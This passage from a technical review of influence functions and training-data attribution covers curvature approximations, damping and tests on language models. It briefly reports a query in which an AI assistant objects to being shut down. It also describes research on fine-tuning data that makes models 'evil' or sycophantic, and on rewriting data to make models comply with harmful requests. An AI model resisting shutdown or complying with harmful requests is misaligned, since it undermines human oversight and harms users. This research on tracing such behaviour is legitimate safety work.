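SPELL makes better use of a small budget, but most of MAGIC's accuracy is lost when there are only a tenth as many replays as queries. The validity of the exact scores also depends on the task. Removing 5% of the data instead of 1% lowered the LDS from 0.909 to 0.778 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 0.996 for the language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of short stories.

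### Different runs, different limits

The positive and negative results mostly concern different calculations and different training recipes. The table compares tests of the derivative through training.

| Training run | Steps differentiated | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom's recipe | 600 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' recipe | 2,000 | 0.91 |
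| Language model fine-tuned on TinyStories | 256 | 0.995 |
| 152-million-parameter arithmetic model | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86-million-parameter arithmetic model, 256 blocks per batch | 400 | −0.08 |
| 86-million-parameter arithmetic model, limited gradient | 30,518 | 0.17 to 0.22 |

How well a first-order prediction works depends on how much the training recipe amplifies small differences, not just on the number of steps. Such predictions worked over 2,000 steps for an image classifier but failed over 400 for a language model. Schioppa and colleagues are right that this amplification can make a first-order prediction useless, but MAGIC shows that this doesn't happen in every complete training run.

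Where MAGIC predicts retraining accurately, nonlinearity can't explain a poor score on the same test by another method, such as influence functions computed at the end of training. But MAGIC's accuracy doesn't show that the inverse-Hessian formula approximates the right derivative. The convergence theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives conditions under which it does, but one requires the response to stay bounded. The explosive growth in the arithmetic model suggests that this condition can fail badly in practice.

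The two methods may also suit different questions. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds would give the average effect of a removal. This could take many replays, because rankings of the same text blocks under different seeds correlated at only 0.00 to 0.08 in *MathaMAGICal*. At a correlation of 0.05, the averages from two separate groups of 19 seeds would correlate at about 0.5.

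Influence was more consistent across runs for broad categories of data than for individual blocks. Worked solutions and arithmetic facts repeatedly had high influence, both helpful and harmful. When the researchers removed all worked solutions and continued training with three seeds, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. Removing the arithmetic facts lowered the average to 126. Someone choosing data for a future model can therefore learn more from these categories than from one run's ranking of individual blocks.

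## How much does accurate curvature matter?

No practical method inverts the exact Hessian of a large network, so researchers replace it with a matrix that is easier to invert, or leave it out and compare gradients directly. They can test whether the inverse Hessian explains why influence functions work by measuring how well each substitute predicts the results of retraining. Curvature is at least part of the explanation if better approximations steadily improve the predictions, but not if plain gradient products predict just as well.

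### The formula as a filter

The eigenvectors of the Gauss–Newton Hessian G are perpendicular directions in parameter space, each with its own curvature h. In each direction, multiply the query gradient's component by the training example's component and call the product p. The damped influence score is then

score = sum over all directions of p / (h + λ)

Without the division, the sum is the dot product of the two gradients, which is GradSim. The division gives steep directions less weight and shallow ones more.

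Suppose there are three directions, with curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0, and three training examples, each with a nonzero product in only one direction.

| Example | Curvature of its direction | Gradient product | Score, λ = 0.001 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.0909 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 9.90 | 5.00 | 0.0100 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.0010 |

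With λ = 0.001, C ranks first and A last. With λ = 100, the order reverses and matches that of the plain gradient products. The divisors are then 110, 100.1 and 100, so dividing barely changes the relative sizes. As *Steering by Influence* points out, the score becomes plain gradient similarity as λ grows without limit.

If G is exact and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, example C can't exist. A direction has zero curvature in G only if moving along it doesn't change the predictions on any training example to first order, so no training example's gradient has a component in that direction. But an approximation of G can wrongly have zero curvature in a direction where an example's gradient does have a component, and light damping then inflates that example's score.

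Damping can also enlarge a weight instead of shrinking it when used with the exact Hessian, which may have negative curvatures. Adding 0.1 to a curvature of −0.101 leaves −0.001, which changes the weight from about −10 to −1,000. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) states that λ must be larger than the size of the most negative curvature to make every curvature positive.

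### Factoring the curvature of one layer

For large networks, the most common substitute for the exact G is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) or its eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC. Both approximate G one layer at a time.

Take a linear layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and no biases, so it has a million weights. For one example, let a be the list of inputs and δ the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs. The slope for the weight from input j to output i is δᵢ × aⱼ. For the usual losses, the layer's part of G contains the average product of every pair of these slopes, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. That makes a trillion entries. The approximation goes as follows:

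1. Ignore all coupling between layers, so that each layer has a separate matrix to invert.
2. Assume that the inputs a and the output slopes δ are independent. The average of aⱼ × aₗ × δᵢ × δₘ then splits into the average of aⱼ × aₗ times the average of δᵢ × δₘ.
3. Store these averages in two matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output slopes. Together they have two million entries.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A and S. Pairing an eigenvector of A with one of S gives a direction for the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature in that direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues.
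5. For EK-FAC, keep the directions but replace each curvature with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. This requires another pass over the data and a million more stored numbers.

To apply the inverse, the algorithm rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back.

A layer with one weight illustrates EK-FAC's correction. Suppose the input is 2 on one example and 0 on another, and the output slope is also 2 and 0. The squares of each average 2, so K-FAC multiplies these averages and gives a curvature of 4. The squared gradients are 16 and 0, and EK-FAC averages them to get the correct value, 8. If the slopes were 0 and 2 instead, K-FAC would still give 4, but the correct value would be 0. K-FAC is wrong in both cases because it ignores whether large inputs and large slopes occur on the same examples.

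In a layer with many weights, the directions can be wrong too, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, need a further assumption that slopes at different positions are uncorrelated.

### More accurate inverses with the same damping

Iterative solvers avoid these assumptions. LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang used, repeatedly adjusts a trial answer x to bring (G + λI)x closer to the query gradient. The steepest curvature limits the step size, which makes progress slow in shallow directions. With curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0, damping of 0.001 and steps of about 0.1, the error in the steep direction disappears almost at once. Shrinking the error tenfold takes about 230 steps in the shallow direction and about 23,000 in the flat one. Stopping after 100 steps has roughly the effect of adding 0.1 to the damping, a hundred times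 the intended value.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two approaches in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer, measures how far that answer is from solving the equation, and uses EK-FAC again to convert the remaining error into a correction. Repeating this brings the answer closer to the one the true damped Gauss–Newton inverse would give. Because EK-FAC already divides by roughly the right curvatures, shallow directions converge at a rate closer to that of steep ones. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations per query, whereas LiSSA can need thousands.

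The ASTRA experiments covered small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. They measured the LDS with 100 random halves of the training data and 100 queries. For GPT-2 alone, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping in each setting, so any difference in their scores came from the accuracy of the inverse.

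ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every setting. With a single trained network, its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several networks often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where the LDS with averaging was 0.6 for ASTRA and 0.25 for EK-FAC, probably because EK-FAC makes an extra assumption about convolutional layers. ASTRA also improved SOURCE, the segmented version of unrolling, which needs similar inverses.

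Averaging over networks helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. A likely reason is that averaging cancels errors that vary between networks, but not a bias that EK-FAC introduces in all of them.

Wang and colleagues also tested which directions produce the gains. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, with damping of 0.0001, they kept only the part of the solution in directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the steep directions. It also kept rising during the calculation after the steep directions had converged. This is direct evidence that the filter improves predictions, because GradSim and heavily damped formulas give shallow directions too little weight relative to steep ones.

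It also casts doubt on several published comparisons in which influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than plain dot products. The LiSSA calculations may have stopped before reaching the directions that matter.

### Which approximation loses the most

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) compared five matrices to separate the steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC: the Hessian, the full Gauss–Newton matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix without coupling between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. They used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each, about 5,000 runs. They inverted every curvature larger than 0.0001 in absolute value and set the rest of the inverse to zero, instead of using damping.

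The LDS generally followed that order, with the exact Hessian at or near the top and K-FAC at the bottom. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total increase in curvature error and the total fall in LDS, for networks of depth 8 and width 16.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
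| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Drop coupling between layers | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Factor each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Drop eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

After 10 epochs, switching from the exact Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix caused only 4% of the curvature error but 72% of the fall in LDS. The Gauss–Newton matrix omits a part of the Hessian that is proportional to the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which is large early in training. It is the right matrix for the PBRF, but in this partly trained network the exact Hessian gave better predictions of retraining. After 1,000 epochs the switch made little difference. The five methods' scores were also closer together by then, so the percentages in the last column are shares of a smaller total fall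 in LDS.

Hong and colleagues identify the missing eigenvalue correction as the main source of both curvature error and lost accuracy. In these networks, it was the largest source of error after 10 and 100 epochs, but never the largest source of lost LDS. A small overall error can therefore lower LDS more than a large one, depending on which directions it affects. Deeper networks had stronger coupling between layers and lower scores with every matrix.

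The ordering is good evidence that accuracy helps, because the comparison averages over so many seeds. But the networks were tiny, and the researchers tested only one cutoff, 0.0001, when a different one could change the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from the eigenvalue correction on GPT-2-type models, though they tested whether the scores recover relevant sentences rather than whether the scores predict the results of retraining.

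### When the correction does almost nothing

At larger scale, even computing a stable inverse is difficult. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several options for models that process images and text, using the curvature of about 600 million parameters.

The first attempt used the raw Hessian with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that assumes every curvature is positive. The Hessian had strongly negative curvatures, and the answer depended on when the solver stopped. The largest influence score was 0.19 after 10 iterations, 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160. None of the ten highest-ranked training examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160. The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative curvatures, but the solver still failed to reduce its error reliably, even with substantial damping.

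An empirical Fisher matrix was much more stable. Yao and colleagues built it from 32 examples by averaging the outer product of each example's actual gradient with itself. It therefore has nonzero curvature in at most 32 directions. In all the others, the filter divides by λ alone and leaves the relative sizes of the gradient's components unchanged. The corrected query gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the original, so the method was nearly the same as GradSim.

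The usual checks didn't reveal that the curvature correction had little effect. The solver's relative error was about one in a million, and matrices built from separate sets of examples gave rankings with a correlation of 0.993, but both results were good because the correction changed so little. Stable influence scores are therefore weak evidence that a method has used curvature. If a method succeeds when its correction has so little effect, its success can't be attributed to the inverse Hessian.

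Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC instead. In small tests where they could compute the target curvature directly, its results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact ones. Their study shows how easily the curvature correction can fail or disappear at scale. It doesn't show that plain gradient products predict equally well, because they didn't retrain models to compare the options.

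Other experiments do compare EK-FAC with the plain gradient product by retraining models. In the earlier Pythia-14M test, EK-FAC's LDS was only slightly higher than the plain product's. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the documents that each method ranked highest for a set of factual questions, then retrained the language model. Removing the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 30% with EK-FAC's rankings and by only 7% with the plain gradient product's.

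They then removed the residual factor from the gradients, because it almost eliminates the contribution of tokens the model already predicts confidently. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. With these changes, the drop in accuracy grew to 46% for EK-FAC and 23% for the plain product. Curvature still helped, but much of the plain product's original weakness came from the gradients it compared. On one synthetic task, the same changes gave both methods nearly perfect recall of the relevant documents, so curvature could add little.

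The retraining evidence suggests that inverse curvature contributes to the success of influence functions. The strongest support comes from ASTRA, where a more accurate inverse raised the LDS while the damping stayed the same. But the gradients contain much of the useful information, and how much curvature adds depends on the model and the test.

### Is damping an error, a help or a different question?

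The accounts of influence differ on what happens when λ changes. The table applies the earlier derivations to predicting the results of retraining.

| Account | Effect of damping | Best λ for predicting retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of an optimum | Harmless only if small | Close to zero |
| Penalised local change (PBRF) | Changes the question | No prediction |
| Derivative of the training run | Helpful, because it imitates finite training | About 1/(step size × number of steps) |
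| Map between distributions | Harmless only if small | Close to zero |
| Covariance over nearby models | Changes which models count as nearby | No prediction |
| Linearised network | Correct if it matches the penalty used in training | The strength of that penalty |

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* gives another reason damping could help. Damping keeps the predicted parameter change small enough for a quadratic approximation to the loss to be accurate.

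Measurements of the LDS suggest that intermediate damping works best. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied λ for several methods on MNIST, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and WikiText-2. As λ increased, the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradients, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models.

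They also showed that too little damping explained why TRAK's LDS had fallen when Park and colleagues compressed the gradients less. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly under light damping, but once λ was well chosen, more dimensions gave a better score.

The LDS could peak at a λ above zero even if the ideal λ is zero, as the classical and transport accounts imply, because damping makes the equation easier to solve and limits the harm from wrongly estimated curvatures. Such a peak is therefore not conclusive evidence against those accounts. The ASTRA experiments succeeded with a λ taken from the unrolled account, which shows that this rule works reasonably well, but not that it gives the best value.

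To separate these explanations, researchers could train a small network with several training lengths and weight decay strengths. For each combination, they would use an accurate solver to compute influence scores over a wide range of λ and find the λ that gives the highest LDS. The retrained models don't depend on λ, so each combination would need only one set of them.

If the step size times the number of steps is 10, the unrolled account predicts a best damping λ of about 0.1, or about 0.05 if training lasts twice as long. The linearised account predicts that the best λ doesn't change with training length but rises with stronger weight decay. If the best λ instead moved towards zero as the solver became more accurate, damping had mainly been compensating for errors in the inverse.

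## What tests on language models show

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Retraining a large language model even once is often too expensive, so researchers test influence scores on these models in other ways. Their tests can support three different claims:

- Relevance: the training examples with the highest scores have something to do with the query.
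- Prediction: the scores forecast how the model would change if its training data changed.
- Control: someone who edits the training data by following the scores gets the change they wanted.

A relevant training example may have had no effect on the model. Removing a large block of relevant text can change a model even if the individual influence scores are wrong, so controlling a model this way doesn't require accurate predictions.

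### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four pretrained language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, such as a factual sentence, a piece of code or a role-play. The training examples were 512-token passages from the pretraining data. To reduce computation, the researchers used EK-FAC, included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron layers, and searched a fraction of the data. They selected some passages with a keyword filter, which favours those that share words with the query, and scanned others without a filter.

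The top passages for larger models had a more abstract similarity to the query. When the query was an AI assistant objecting to being shut down, the smallest model's top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to existing without a bishop nearby. The largest model's top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer is sorry that its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar shift in programming, mathematics and influence between languages. For role-play, the top passages mostly contained or described similar behaviour, which the researchers took as a sign of imitation rather than planning.

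The assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model, so the scores indicate which texts make such answers likely in a pretrained model, but not why the assistant gave them.

No single passage accounted for a completion. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of a passage should multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise of about 11%, were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If these estimates are right, retraining without one passage would usually show very little effect, even without the noise from random seeds.

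They also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a passage would need to mention the office before George Washington. This could be an accurate finding about the models. They learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so the reversed passage trains a different prediction. It could also be a limitation of the formula, which describes only small changes to a finished model. Retraining with reversed passages would help decide between these explanations.

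Grosse and colleagues validated their scores by comparing them with the PBRF, not with the results of retraining. On small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both matched it better than plain gradient products. The language model test used five queries and only an approximate PBRF. In that model, plain gradient products picked passages with no noticeable connection to the query. The study is therefore good evidence that the method finds relevant passages, but it tests the method's predictions only for the local change that the PBRF describes. The researchers expected the method to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

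### Finding the texts that state a fact

Researchers can test relevance more strictly with factual questions, because they can check whether a retrieved text states the answer. The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Sindlinger and colleagues summarise three tests on language models, with mostly discouraging results. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on facts it hadn't already learned and found that BM25 traced them better than TracIn. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving texts that state a fact. TrackStar compares compressed gradients and uses them to estimate curvature. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language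 Models* (2025), Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the fact in question was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

These results show that influence scores are a poor way to find texts that state a given fact, but not necessarily that the scores measure influence incorrectly. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may have learned to do so partly from texts that mention Paris without stating that it is the capital. To find out whether the texts that state a fact are the ones that influence the model's answer, researchers have to train a model without them.

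### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with up to 356 million parameters. The test had three steps:

1. Find the training sentences that contain a pattern or fact, and train one model with them and another without them.
2. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong. For grammar, a model is right if it gives "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself".
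3. Score a sample of about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Count how many of the top ten contain the pattern or fact.

They compared GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients scaled to unit length. The table shows the results for the largest grammar models, in per cent.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten on target, GradSim | Top ten on target, TrackStar | Top ten on target, K-FAC |
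|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best of the influence methods on every pattern, which is further evidence that curvature helps. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives such as "himself", but this isn't impressive because the researchers had used the same words to find the reflexive sentences. It matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

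The methods did worse on facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences were on target for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse than the best influence method when the researchers subtracted the score for a wrong sentence from the score for the correct one, because the two sentences differed only in a name, such as "France" or "Germany". BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the correct sentence alone, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier ones.

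Most of the off-target sentences that K-FAC ranked highly for grammar queries were still related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. For negative words such as "anymore", some sentences contained only a negation or only a word of that kind. The on-target sentences often closely matched the query's wording. In the largest model, 96% of those found for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the query.

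For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. These groups overlap with the 22% of sentences that had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence. Other sentences expressed the right relation, such as "capital of", but for a different place or for no place relevant to the query.

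The results on facts may understate how often the methods were right. A sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both names, but the researchers had also removed sentences with just one of the names if that name was fairly rare. So some sentences counted as wrong may be ones whose removal helped the model lose the fact.

Random variation between training runs is another problem. The full Wikipedia model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 158 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing data sometimes helped by removing the source of a wrong answer. But they trained each model only once, and the data order differed between models, so the filtered model may have missed some of the 261 facts by chance. The grammar results were clearer. For the "there" pattern, 69 sentence pairs changed in the expected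 direction and only one in the other.

This is a much stronger test of relevance than inspecting top passages, because retraining shows that the target data matter as a group, but it tests prediction only coarsely. The researchers didn't remove the off-target sentences and retrain, so we don't know whether "the boy hurt his knee" helped the model learn reflexives or merely resembled the query.

### Measuring a trait instead of a sentence

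The loss on a query depends on all its words, including ones that have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measurement inside the model:

m(θ) = v · a(x; θ)

Here a(x; θ) is the list of activations in one layer when the model processes x, and v is a direction that represents a trait, such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

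For one violent answer, ordinary influence picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, some of which matched incidental words in the answer. Concept Influence picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues then tested whether they could use the rankings to control a model's behavior. They used four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on selected parts of the data, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained models were.

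Removing the highest-ranked examples generally reduced the trait, and training only on those examples strengthened it. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence across the datasets and traits. With the insecure code, Qwen's evil score was only about 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times that after training on the selected part. Part of this increase probably came from leaving out the harmless half of the data.

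They also simplified the formula to derive methods that need less compute. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, and ignoring how parameter changes affect activations differently on different inputs, leaves only a comparison between v and the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations. Projection Difference approximates this comparison by measuring how much further along v the activations for the training response are than those for the model's own response. The simplest method, Vector Filter, omits the model's own response and takes the dot product of v with the example's activations.

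For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian, while Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57. The two faster methods often worked well, and Projection Difference worked best for sycophancy in Qwen on two of the four datasets. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look very different from the evil behaviour they can cause.

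Vector Filter did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the benchmark score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8.

These experiments show that rankings of training examples can be used to control a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence for any account of influence, because a method can find harmful data from its content. Vector Filter uses no parameter gradients and does not estimate the effect of training on an example.

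### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Other researchers had already doubted that influence scores give much control over language models. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li, Zhao, Li and Sun, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, for the finding that large scores can accompany negligible changes in the meaning of a model's behaviour. This may be because the formula usually predicts a change in loss, and a model's loss on an answer can change without changing what the model writes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites the same study and a July 2026 forum post for the finding that deleting or upweighting examples selected by influence often works little better than doing the same to random ones.

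The 2026 paper tests whether the problem lies in the selected examples or in what researchers do with them. It covers four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instruction-response pairs. The main behaviour it studies is abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It measures this by the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 such questions.

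The researchers used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of examples predicted to help abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to harm it most. They then retrained each model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or replacing each response with one that either abstained or answered. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. They kept the order of the training data fixed across runs.

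Deleting examples or doubling their weight gave unstable results, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and changing the size of the weight didn't help. Rewriting the responses moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The effect often appeared early in training and then faded when the rewritten examples had been labelled helpful, but it could keep growing when they had been labelled harmful.

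The researchers repeated the test on OLMo2-7B, with refusal of harmful requests as the behavior being tested. The table shows scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, helpful | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, helpful | HarmBench, harmful | HarmBench, random |
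|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples should have strengthened refusal, but both scores fell slightly. Deleting them should have weakened refusal more than deleting random examples, but it weakened refusal less. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, although the advantage of selecting them by influence varied. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones.

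Rewriting the helpful examples to teach the model to refuse also lowered its score on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252. The researchers attribute the drop to excessive refusal, but that may not be the whole explanation, since rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the score to 0.252.

Rewriting the responses doesn't test the influence formula's prediction, because a new response has a new gradient. A simpler explanation for why rewriting works is that the formula finds instructions related to the behaviour, and training on new answers to them teaches the behaviour directly. Many of the selected abstention examples did involve unanswerable questions. Selecting examples by how strongly the model's activations represented unanswerability worked about as well when the new responses answered the question. It worked much less well when the new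 responses abstained, probably because many of the examples selected this way already had abstaining responses.

The paper therefore supports the claims that influence functions find relevant training examples and allow a form of control, but its deletion and weighting experiments are evidence against the claim that they predict the effects of changing the training data. That evidence is not conclusive, because 2.5% of the data is a large change for an estimate based on a derivative, and many similar examples remain after a deletion. Influence was also measured on the probability of particular responses, whereas the evaluation counted how often the model abstained.

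### Which account fits these results

The results on relevance fit the accounts that describe the finished model. In the linearised account, features shared with the query would explain why sentences with only part of a grammatical pattern rank highly. They would also explain why passages with the same theme but different words score highly in larger models, which probably have more abstract features. The covariance account predicts something similar. The PBRF account also fits, and Grosse and colleagues compared their scores directly with the PBRF.

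The classical account fits these results less well. If the scores were good estimates of the derivative of retraining, deleting helpful examples should usually have weakened the behaviour more than deleting random ones. Some derivative may still predict fine-tuning, since MAGIC succeeded on Gemma-2B, where EK-FAC did no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with a smoother training recipe and measured loss rather than behaviour, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that computing scores from a single checkpoint may explain much of the failure.

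None of these language model studies properly tests the distributional account, because that would require many seeds for each change to the data. The disagreement between seeds in *MathaMAGICal* suggests that using many seeds matters.
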